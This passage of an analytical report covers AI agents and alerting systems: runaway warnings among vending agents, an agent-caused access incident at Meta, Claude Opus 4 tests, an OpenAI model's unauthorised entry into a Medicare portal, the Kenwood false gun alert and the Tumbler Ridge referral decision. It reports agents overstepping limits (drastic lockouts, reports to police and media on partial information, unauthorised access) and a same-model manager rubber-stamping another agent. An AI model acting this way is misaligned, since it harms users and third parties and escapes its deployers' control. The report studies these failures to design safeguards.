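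These results do not give a rate of false alarms, because a model could finish with a large balance after sending several absurd warnings. To find the rate, someone would have to read the messages and count the warnings. *AutoVend* (2026), another benchmark of vending businesses, similarly notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

#### Agents that reinforce one another

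Andon Labs found that agents' language became more extreme as they exchanged messages with themselves and with other agents. In one case, customers were asking for refunds, which staff handle by hand, and staff had not responded for about half an hour. An agent acting as chief executive described this as a nuclear apocalypse in its payments and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. In the worst cases, according to Andon Labs, the sense of urgency led agents to stop using their tools efficiently. The company saw no agent act on its talk of power. A human reviewer blocked at least one misguided message, an agent's email to MIT about licensing algorithms for a customer who was only pretending to have a $1 million budget.

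Putting one agent in charge of another may not help. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shopkeeping agent whose AI manager ran on the same model. The manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots and approved its requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually solved this with firmer instructions.

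The shopkeeper agent also accepted alarms from people too easily. When an employee claimed to have seen people take items without paying, the agent proposed to message the unidentified thieves and demand payment. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for less than the minimum wage. Both responses were unsuitable, and the agent made them before anyone had checked the fridge.

#### The Meta incident

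An agent's message can cause harm when people or systems act on it. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) summarises an incident at Meta in March 2026. An AI agent posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum, and the events that followed gave engineers access to systems they had no permission to see. No outside attacker was involved. The account is second-hand and brief, so it is weak evidence of exactly how the access spread, but it suggests that organisations need to control what happens after an agent posts a message as well as what the agent can do directly.

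Few organisations are in a position to keep one alert from setting off others. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from end to end and only 17% monitored interactions between agents. Reid and colleagues write that when agents work across organisations, failures can occur that are beyond any single organisation's controls.

### Should an agent contact the authorities?

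The FBI email came from a misunderstanding, but models have also contacted authorities in tests that simulated serious wrongdoing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025, describes tests that gave the model access to a command line and told it to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the media and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

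There is a serious case for letting agents report to someone other than the managers who receive internal reports. An agent that processes every document in a company may be the first to find evidence of fraud, and those managers may be the ones committing it. If lives are at risk, an agent that reports only to them could leave the victims without help. Human whistleblowers also act on partial information, and most people would not want them to keep quiet until they were certain.

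An employee can ask a colleague, remember last year's audit or notice that a document looks like a training exercise, but an agent may have only the files in front of it, and someone who wants to harm a company could plant false ones. A model may also handle far more tasks than an employee. Suppose it carries out a million tasks, ten of which involve a serious crime. If it reports nine of the ten and 0.01% of the harmless tasks, the authorities will receive nine correct reports and about 100 false ones. Tests in which every scenario contains a crime measure how often the model reports crimes, but not how often it reports harmless tasks.

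Reports from the same model can also falsely appear to confirm each other. If agents at two companies misread the same kind of invoice and each reports a fraud, an investigator may treat the reports as independent evidence even though the errors have the same source.

For now, the case against is stronger, at least for agents that act alone. An agent can still usefully report what it has observed if it has an internal route that bypasses the managers it suspects, such as the authorised channel with an urgent shortcut that Slavkovik and colleagues propose. The person who receives the report can check the evidence and contact the authorities. The objection about corrupt managers still applies if they also control this route, so the deployer should put someone in charge of it who does not report to them.

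### Slowing a cascade without missing an emergency

**Group alerts by cause.** The monitoring system can combine alerts about the same agent, records and period into one case, which would turn the three warnings about weekly rents into one. In 1979, grouping would have given officers one case with four displays attached, which might have made the common source easier to see. Grouping does not correct an agent that has misread the situation, but it would have put Haiku's daily threats in a single case about one late order.

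Grouping alerts can put a real emergency in the wrong group. If someone steals the tenant database while the agent is entering wrong rents, the alert about the theft could sit unread in a case labelled "rents". A new kind of harm or a higher severity level should therefore open a new case, even when the same agent is involved.

**Each alert should record where it came from.** It should name the monitor that made the first observation, the data that monitor used and everyone who has passed the alert on. Anyone reading the council's alert would then see that it was based on the agency's own warning. In June 1980, officers could see that all the false data had come over the line from NORAD, but NORAD had no way to see what it was sending. Afterwards, NORAD added a display of outgoing messages and programs that trace each message as it is prepared. It also stopped using blank attack warnings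 to test its lines.

At Meta, a label showing that the advice came from an agent and that nobody had checked it might have made readers more careful. A label would not have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet much, because the model had made the mistake itself. Recording the origin takes almost no time, but reviewers may start to ignore any alert with only one source, even though one sensor or one frightened customer is sometimes the only source available.

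A cap on how many messages each agent can send would have stopped Haiku's daily threats and most of the notes about the payment apocalypse. It would have made no difference in 1979, when one false input was enough. It also works badly in a fast attack, when a monitor may have good reason to raise fifty alerts in a minute. The system should always deliver the first alert of each kind and any increase in severity. It should add the rest to a count that the reviewer can see, because a sudden jump in that count may be the best sign of an attack.

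**Alerts can expire** after a set time unless a monitor renews them with a fresh observation. This remedy fits the vending cases best. If the "order is missing" alert had lapsed the next morning, and renewing it had required another look at the stock, the monitor would probably have found the goods. Expiry might also have kept the council from acting on the morning's warning after the agency had corrected the rents. An organisation that has already responded to an alert also needs an explicit cancellation.

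Letting an alert expire is risky when the evidence for it can disappear. For example, an attacker who switches off a monitor also stops it from renewing its alert. A safer design lets the automatic response, such as slowing the agent down, expire but keeps the case open until a person closes it. An alert about a serious harm should go to a reviewer before it lapses.

**The system can limit how many times agents pass on an alert without new evidence.** When an alert reaches the limit, the system sends it to a person. If each alert sets off an average of 1.2 more (R = 1.2), a limit of two passes keeps the average total to 3.64 alerts, including the first. Without a limit, the average total would keep growing. In the invented chain of messages about the rents, a person would have seen the alert before the fourth agent asked for a shutdown. At NORAD, people decided at each stage whether a possible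 threat should go further, and only about one in 37 reached the second stage.

If an alert can be forwarded only a set number of times, a true warning may reach that limit before it reaches someone who can act. An alert from a small office may have to go through a regional office and a head office, and at night the last person it can reach may be asleep. Alerts should go straight to the person with the authority to decide, with someone on call, so that they need little forwarding. If an alert crosses into another organisation, the limit works only if that organisation keeps the count.

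**Independent confirmation before an irreversible step** did the most to end the NORAD alarms, and SAC strengthened it afterwards. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. After June 1980, under most conditions, he first had to compare the data from the sensors with the data from NORAD. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep judging whether an attack was under way separate from responding to it.

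In the other cases, checking the stock would have prevented the email to the FBI, and a human reviewer stopped the email to MIT. At Meta, the owner of each system could have refused the extra access, whatever the forum post recommended. The confirmation has to come from a different kind of evidence, not from a second agent that reads the same messages.

Waiting for confirmation is most dangerous when a threat is fast and only one source can detect it. Missiles launched from submarines could arrive sooner than those from the Soviet Union. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to send crews to their bombers because the aircraft would have had only a few minutes to escape an attack, and noted that this did not automatically send the bombers on a nuclear mission. A deployer can likewise pause an agent on a single flag while someone looks for confirmation. The deployer should also set a deadline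 after which a named person decides using the evidence available.

The senators also asked whether staff, who had handled the false data well, could have recognised a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of an error. The question remained relevant because false events continued after NORAD's repairs, according to GAO's later testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. A deployer can test whether its own staff could do this by starting a false cascade in a rehearsal and then adding a realistic emergency in the middle of it.

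## Passing an alert to another organisation, and cancelling it

When the benefits agency warns the city council about wrong rents, council staff decide who reads the warning, how soon, and what to do about it. If the agency later withdraws the warning, it depends on the same staff to notice. In a recent case in Maryland, police acted on an alert that staff had cancelled 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. In a recent Australian case, by contrast, a warning about a real intrusion took weeks to leave the company that had discovered it, and nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

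### Kenwood High School, October 2025

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert software to search security-camera images for guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a local councilman, describes the procedure. Trained safety-department staff review each alert immediately. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Other administrators and staff receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

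On Monday 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating a packet of crisps. The joint statement gives the times of the events that followed.

| Time | Event | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software raises an alert | 0 |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it | 1–2 |
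| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours | 13 |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | 19 |

The Baltimore Banner gives the same times but cites school officials, so the times still come from the records of the organisations involved. Allen told the newspaper that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him; they found the empty crisp packet.

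Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal missed the cancellation after opening the alert from a text message, following a link to the video and pausing it to enlarge the image. The Inspector General said someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text that cancels the alert. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

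Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. This is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which the safety department notifies the police only after validating an alert. It fits better with the original plan, in which alerts would go to administrators, school police officers and the county police. An official described that plan when the district introduced the software, according to WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023).

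Each extra recipient is another person who can act on an alert after it has been cancelled. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance, for each cancelled alert, of missing the cancellation and calling the police. Over 1,000 cancelled alerts, 15 recipients would make an average of 1.5 mistaken calls, and three recipients would make 0.3. The district has had thousands of alerts since 2023, and the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, so anyone who reports an alert without checking its status will nearly always be wrong.

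The message also changed as it was passed on. The software had found an object that resembled a gun, and three people had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. The officers, however, were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. One of the three reviewers worked with the officers' own department, but this did not help the officers in the cars.

#### Did the system work as designed?

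Omnilert told The Independent that its involvement had ended with the review and that "the system operated as designed". The school district also said at first that the software had worked as intended. A Particle.news summary, *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*, reports that police said officers had responded in proportion to the information they had. Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy organisation, states that the safety department followed its protocol and that the principal contacted the school's officer independently.

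Each of these statements may be accurate about one step. Detection and review were fast, taking about two minutes together. But under this design, an unreviewed alert went to 15 people and the cancellation went out in a separate text message. Councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes very wrong, "you have multiple failure points". Whether the vendor, the district or the police should answer for those failures is a separate question from how to prevent them.

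In Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, an Omnilert spokesperson blames the original error on the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it. The Inspector General attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and found no racial bias because the software detects objects and does not take a person's race into account. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees, and questions whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. The finding about the software doesn't answer that question, which is about the principal's decision. Software that ignores race could also have higher error rates for some groups, since lighting or camera contrast could affect some pupils more than others. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would give stronger evidence of whether the software is biased.

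The district accepted the Inspector General's recommendations. They include reviewing how many people receive alerts, training school executives and police twice a year, and having everyone view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages.

### The Medicare statistics portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model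 accessed anyone's medical records.

On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the times below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The rest come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed by two other outlets. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* covers the meeting on 1 September, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) covers the contacts on 15 and 22 September with the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber-security and intelligence agency) and with OpenAI.

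| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and the incident does not come up | 74 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
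| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email in their daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI took 54 of the 92 days to discover and document the access, and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The email sat unread for only a day and a half, so monitoring the inbox better would have made little difference to the total. Detecting the access earlier would have helped most, followed by notifying Australia earlier.

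The choice of inbox still mattered, because OpenAI sent the email in the middle of the night in Canberra to an address that staff checked once a day. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but its analysts joined the investigation only after the weekend. The wording may also have delayed the response. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff first set out to confirm that the vulnerability existed, as they might with any tip from the public. OpenAI did explain in the text that its own model had already been inside the server. If it had put that first in the subject line, staff might have treated the message as a report of a break-in from the start.

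#### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once it had finished. This reasoning has some merit, because the company was searching billions of past runs, and the activity it found at four Australian public bodies varied widely in seriousness. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the models' attempts to get around access controls failed, and the data they downloaded appear to have been public. A hasty warning could have led the institute to investigate a break-in that hadn't happened.

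But the email was unreliable even after a month of checking. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's later statement, as Gibson reproduces it, corrected this by listing credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia could have spent the month OpenAI spent checking on examining its own records, which OpenAI could not see.

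OpenAI now accepts most of the criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises for the access and concedes that it should have handled its response better. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI will now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates, and that it is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting of breaches, which would add to the existing legal deadlines. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". He also said that Anthropic had found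 no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, so that claim has not been tested there.

### When to send an unconfirmed alert

The Medicare case suggests that organisations should pass on alerts sooner and with less certainty, whereas the Kenwood case suggests the opposite. Which approach is better depends on what the recipient is likely to do first.

A security team that receives an uncertain warning can preserve its logs, look for traces of an intruder and perhaps take a statistics page offline for a day. If the warning is false, the team loses some working time. Suppose that time costs £1,000 and a month's delay in reporting a real intrusion does £50,000 of harm. Under the cost rule for flags, the sender should give notice once the probability of an intrusion exceeds about 2%. OpenAI had probably passed that threshold well before its security team wrote up the incident.

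Police who receive a report of an armed person may arrive with their guns drawn, and a later message cannot undo that. An unconfirmed alert should therefore go first to people who can check it, and to the police only once someone has validated it. At Kenwood this would have delayed a correct alert by no more than two minutes. But two minutes is a long time if someone is shooting, and the official who announced the software in 2023 stressed that "seconds matter". There is a good case for sending the unreviewed alert to someone in the building who can lock the doors, provided that person knows nobody has confirmed it. The district's setup also matters, because Omnilert advertises that its software can verify detections and then lock doors, notify police and send alerts automatically. An alert sent straight to the police this way would have reached them before the three reviewers had finished.

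### Making sure that someone has the alert

In both cases a message arrived on a device or in an inbox, but the sender had no confirmation that the right person had read it. A handover procedure, set up before an emergency, should give the sender that confirmation.

The sender needs a named role to contact, with a person on duty, a deputy and a recently tested telephone number. The benefits agency can agree this with the council in advance. OpenAI cannot do this with everyone, because its agents might affect any organisation with a website. For organisations it has never dealt with, it could call the national cyber-security agency and ask for the right person. The sender should also tell that agency about any incident that affects several organisations, because four organisations that each receive a separate email may not see the whole pattern.

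The recipient should acknowledge the alert within a set time. An automatic reply is not enough, because a server can send one even if nobody has read the alert. The person on duty should repeat the main facts and say what she will do next. If she calls an intrusion a vulnerability, the sender can correct her immediately.

The time allowed for acknowledgement depends on how long the harm will take and how many people the sender may have to try:

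number of attempts × wait per attempt + time the recipient needs to act ≤ time until the harm

Suppose the benefits agency discovers at 3 p.m. that the council will use the wrong rents in its own payments at midnight. The council needs three hours to hold those payments, so the agency has six hours to reach someone there. If it has three contacts to try, it can wait two hours for each to respond. If instead the tenant database is being sent to an outside address, there may be only minutes left, and the agency should call all three at once.

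If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the sender should switch to a second channel that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. If an email and a telephone call each fail to reach anyone 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will fail only 1% of the time. A text message and a call to the same mobile are much less independent, because the phone may be off or out of its owner's reach. OpenAI had an unusually direct second channel on 1 September, when Altman met the deputy prime minister, but it is unclear whether Altman knew of the incident by then.

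#### A provisional notice

The sender should mark an early notice as provisional and separate what it knows from what it is still checking. On 12 August, OpenAI could have written that one of its agents had probably entered the Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, that it had found no sign of access to medical records, and that it had not finished checking for anything else. It could also have asked the agency to preserve its logs and promised another message by a stated time, even if it had nothing new to report.

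Each update should begin with what has changed. A reader who has to compare two long messages may not notice that "no evidence" of access to credentials has been replaced by a list that includes them. According to Antena 3, OpenAI's legal and security staff used AI for some of the wording and layout of the September email, and people checked the final version. A fixed field for "what we have not yet checked" would make an omission easy to see, whether a person or an AI writes the message.

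Early notice carries risks for the sender. The recipient may publish it, lawyers may later quote it, and people will stop reading notices from a company that sends many false ones. Recipients worry about publicity too. The Australian documents show that government staff were concerned OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The two sides can reduce this risk by agreeing in the first call when each will inform the public, but a disagreement about publicity should not delay sharing the technical facts.

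### Cancelling an alert

A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, including anyone it was forwarded to. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the Inspector General's warning that the school district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The principal told the school's officer, the officer called the precinct, and the precinct sent other officers. Those officers would not have been on a list made by the safety department at 7:04 p.m.

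One solution is to give each alert a number and a single live record. A message then contains only a link to the record, which shows the current status above the image. If the principal's link had worked this way, the page would have shown that staff had cancelled the alert at 7:06, provided the principal opened or refreshed it after that. The Inspector General's recommendation to use the app partly achieves this, but only if the app shows the status while the user is zooming in.

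Anyone who forwards the alert should include its number. The police dispatcher can then check the record, or call the safety department, before or after sending a car. Checking after the car is sent avoids delaying the response to a real gun. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, which was probably enough time to find the cancellation and radio the officers. Even if the officers had continued to the school, they would have known that three people had dismissed the image.

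Recipients should have to acknowledge a cancellation just as they acknowledge an alert. The sender can then see who has not responded and call them. The principal's report came 11 minutes after the safety department cancelled the alert, so a rule to call anyone who had not acknowledged the cancellation within two minutes would have left nine minutes to reach the principal.

A thousand cancelled alerts with 15 recipients each would require 15,000 acknowledgements, and people would soon tap the button without reading. Cutting the list to three recipients would reduce the number to 3,000. Holding back the awareness messages until the review is over would reduce it further, because most recipients would never hear about a cancelled alert. However, the district would lose some protection, since a recipient outside the safety department might spot a gun that the reviewers had missed.

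A cancellation can be wrong, so recipients need a way to challenge it. A principal who looks at the same image and disagrees should call the safety department, but one who sees a gun in person has new evidence and should call the police at once, whatever the record shows. The dispatcher needs to know which has happened and can ask, "Did you see the weapon yourself?"

The procedure also has to guard against false cancellations, because an intruder could use one to stop the response to an alert. The recipient of an unexpected cancellation can confirm it through the number already on file, not one given in the message. The cancellation should also state who cancelled the alert, when and on what evidence. At the benefits agency, it should state that the addresses are correct but the rents are still wrong. Otherwise the council may release the wrong payments along with the correct addresses.

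### Rehearsing the whole chain

Testing each step of a handover separately can hide how often the whole handover fails. If there are five steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole handover succeeds only 77% of the time. A rehearsal should therefore start with a test flag in the monitor and continue until the last recipient has acknowledged the cancellation.

The organisations first synchronise their clocks and agree which times to record. The table shows invented results for a rehearsal between the benefits agency and the council at 7 pm.

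| Step | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From the test flag to the reviewer opening it | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| From there to the manager's decision to warn the council | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| From the decision to the council's acknowledgement | 15 minutes | 95 minutes |
| From the acknowledgement to the council being ready to hold payments | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| From the cancellation to the last recipient's acknowledgement | 15 minutes | 140 minutes |

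The warning took 138 minutes to produce a usable response, and 95 of those were spent waiting for the council to acknowledge it, perhaps because the number on file rang in an empty office. A faster monitor would save the agency at most a few minutes. The last row might have a different cause, such as a council officer forwarding the warning to a colleague who wasn't on the agency's list. The two organisations should fix these problems and run the same rehearsal again.

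A study of alerts can easily measure only the first four steps. Maryland is conducting a two-year study of how schools can detect weapons and report them to the police rapidly, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). The speed of an alert matters, but judged by speed alone, the police response at Kenwood would count as a success, because an officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. The study could also measure how long a cancellation takes to reach a patrol car.

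Some rehearsals should include a planned failure. Organisers can hold one on an evening when the main contact is off duty, withhold one person's cancellation to see whether anyone notices, or correct an important fact in the second message. They should pay particular attention to times outside office hours. The Kenwood alert came after school, when the school's officer had to follow a different procedure, and OpenAI's email arrived in Canberra before dawn.

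Rehearsals can cause false alarms, as NORAD's line tests did in 1980. Every test message should carry a label that stays on it when it is forwarded, and one person in each organisation should have the authority to stop the exercise. The rehearsal should also stop before anyone does anything irreversible. The dispatcher can read out which cars she would send without sending them, and the council can prepare to hold payments without doing so. Staff will behave more carefully if they know the time of the test in advance, so the agency may want to tell only the organisers and the police, who should always know beforehand.

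Training is a weak substitute for rehearsing alerts on real phones. The Inspector General could not confirm that Baltimore County's administrators had attended the original Omnilert training, because the district supplied no attendance records. But a principal who had attended could still have missed a text message while enlarging a picture. A rehearsal would have had a good chance of exposing that problem before anyone called the police.

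Even if 20 rehearsals in a row succeed, the 95% interval for the failure rate still extends to about 17%. Full rehearsals take staff time in two or more organisations, so few deployers will manage 20 a year. They can call every number on the contact list each month with little effort, and repeat the full rehearsal whenever a contact, a phone system or the alert software changes.

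## Deciding when to report a user to the police

Reporting a chatbot user to the police can bring officers to that person's home, much as an alert brought them to Kenwood High School. But if an AI company does not report a real plan, people may die. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a user who, eight months later, carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

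### The Tumbler Ridge case

#### What OpenAI has confirmed

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February 2026 that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

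The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attack, when her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen people were injured.

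#### What others have reported or alleged

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the account and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. Later accounts differ on how many employees wanted to report it. The mother of a wounded girl says that 12 employees wanted to contact the authorities, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). The plaintiffs in the current lawsuits say that two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended a report, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

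The content of the user's messages is also uncertain. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* relays Mother Jones magazine's claim that OpenAI banned the account for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall. The magazine does not describe its sources.

The sharpest dispute is over who made the decision. Lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this is false and that the investigators and the legal department report to him. No court has tested either account.

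#### The response, the lawsuits and the bill

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria some months earlier. It can now refer a user if there are signs that violence may be imminent, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its detection thresholds.

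In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Energeticcity.ca, 2026). The wounded girl's mother rejected the apology.

Her family filed the first lawsuit in British Columbia in March. They withdrew it to sue in California instead, partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. Seven families sued there in April, and 30 people who were at the school followed in September. The province and the local school district sued on 21 September. They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

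By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. It argues that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that it had no duty to warn the police. It has also asked to move the case to a court in British Columbia, and the judge set a hearing on that request for 17 December. On 3 December she ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show what the reviewers saw. OpenAI is separately contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports.

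Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June. Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* explains that the bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, with penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It would not make them search for harmful content. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* adds that companies would need crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Regulations would settle many of the details, so it is unclear what these protocols would require companies to report to the police.

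Bill C-34 was still before Parliament on 19 October, when the government tabled a statement of how it affects constitutional rights (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Officials expected the bill to take about a year to pass and the new regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and a trained reviewer examines it together with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate the case. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, the company investigates further and scores the risk against structured criteria, with advice from mental-health and behavioural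 experts in difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Banning a user and reporting them to the police are separate decisions. A user can appeal against a ban, but an appeal is little help against a report, because officers may act on the report before the user knows about it.

OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The company gives no breakdown of the figure. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it also gives no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new criteria have increased the number.

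Anthropic has people review flags before it contacts the police. It says it may share user information in limited emergencies if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*. In that case, Claude's safety systems flagged an entry by a woman who was using Claude like a diary. A reviewer judged it a credible threat and reported it, and she is now charged with making a written threat.

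The Florida law requires the threat to be made in a way that lets another person see it. A court may have to decide whether words typed to a chatbot meet that requirement if the only person who read them was the company's reviewer. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. OpenAI has published its test, but not the structured criteria behind it.

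### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, 120 of whom are planning an attack, and the company's process reports 80% of those 120 and 0.01% of everyone else. The police would receive 96 correct reports and about 120,000 wrong ones, so roughly one report in 1,250 would be correct. The other 24 people planning an attack would go unreported.

| Assumptions | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Share correct |
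|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 96 | 120,000 | 0.08% |
| The process reports all 120 planners | 120 | 120,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,200 users are planning an attack | 960 | 120,000 | 0.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.001% | 96 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.0001% | 96 | 1,200 | 7.4% |

Perfect detection would find 24 more planners but barely change the share of reports that are correct. The number of planners and the false-alarm rate affect that share far more. Nobody knows the number of planners, and the company cannot control it, so lowering the false-alarm rate is the best first step.

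A better detector can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more real cases. In early tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images and still found the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Violent plans will probably be harder to tell apart from other violent writing. Abuse is visible in the image itself, but a novelist, an angry teenager or someone planning an attack could write the same violent sentence.

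#### What human review adds

Suppose people read every flag before the company reports anyone. If 120,000 flags arrive each week and each takes ten minutes to read, the company needs about 830 reviewers working the same hours as in the earlier example. Assume they pass on 90% of the correct flags.

| Share of wrong flags that reviewers pass on | Correct reports | Wrong reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
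| 10% | 86 | 12,000 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 86 | 1,200 | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 120 | 42% |

Review makes a big difference if the reviewers are good, but it also means that about ten more people planning violence go unreported. A second team reading the same messages would make some of the same mistakes, so it would help more to have facts from outside the chat, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened the same person elsewhere. The company usually has no way to find these out.

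OpenAI's real process must be much stricter than the unreviewed one in the example. Even if ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users and 200 referrals in a quarter were all wrong, the process would have wrongly reported one user in six million, compared with one in 10,000 in the example. This rate doesn't measure how many planners the process missed.

By the cost rule, reporting users without human review does more good than harm only if a missed attack is more than 1,250 times as bad as a wrong report. If reviewers forward 1% of the wrong flags to the police, that threshold falls to about 14 times. Both thresholds would be ten times as high if the police could stop only one in ten of the attacks reported to them.

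### The case for reporting sooner

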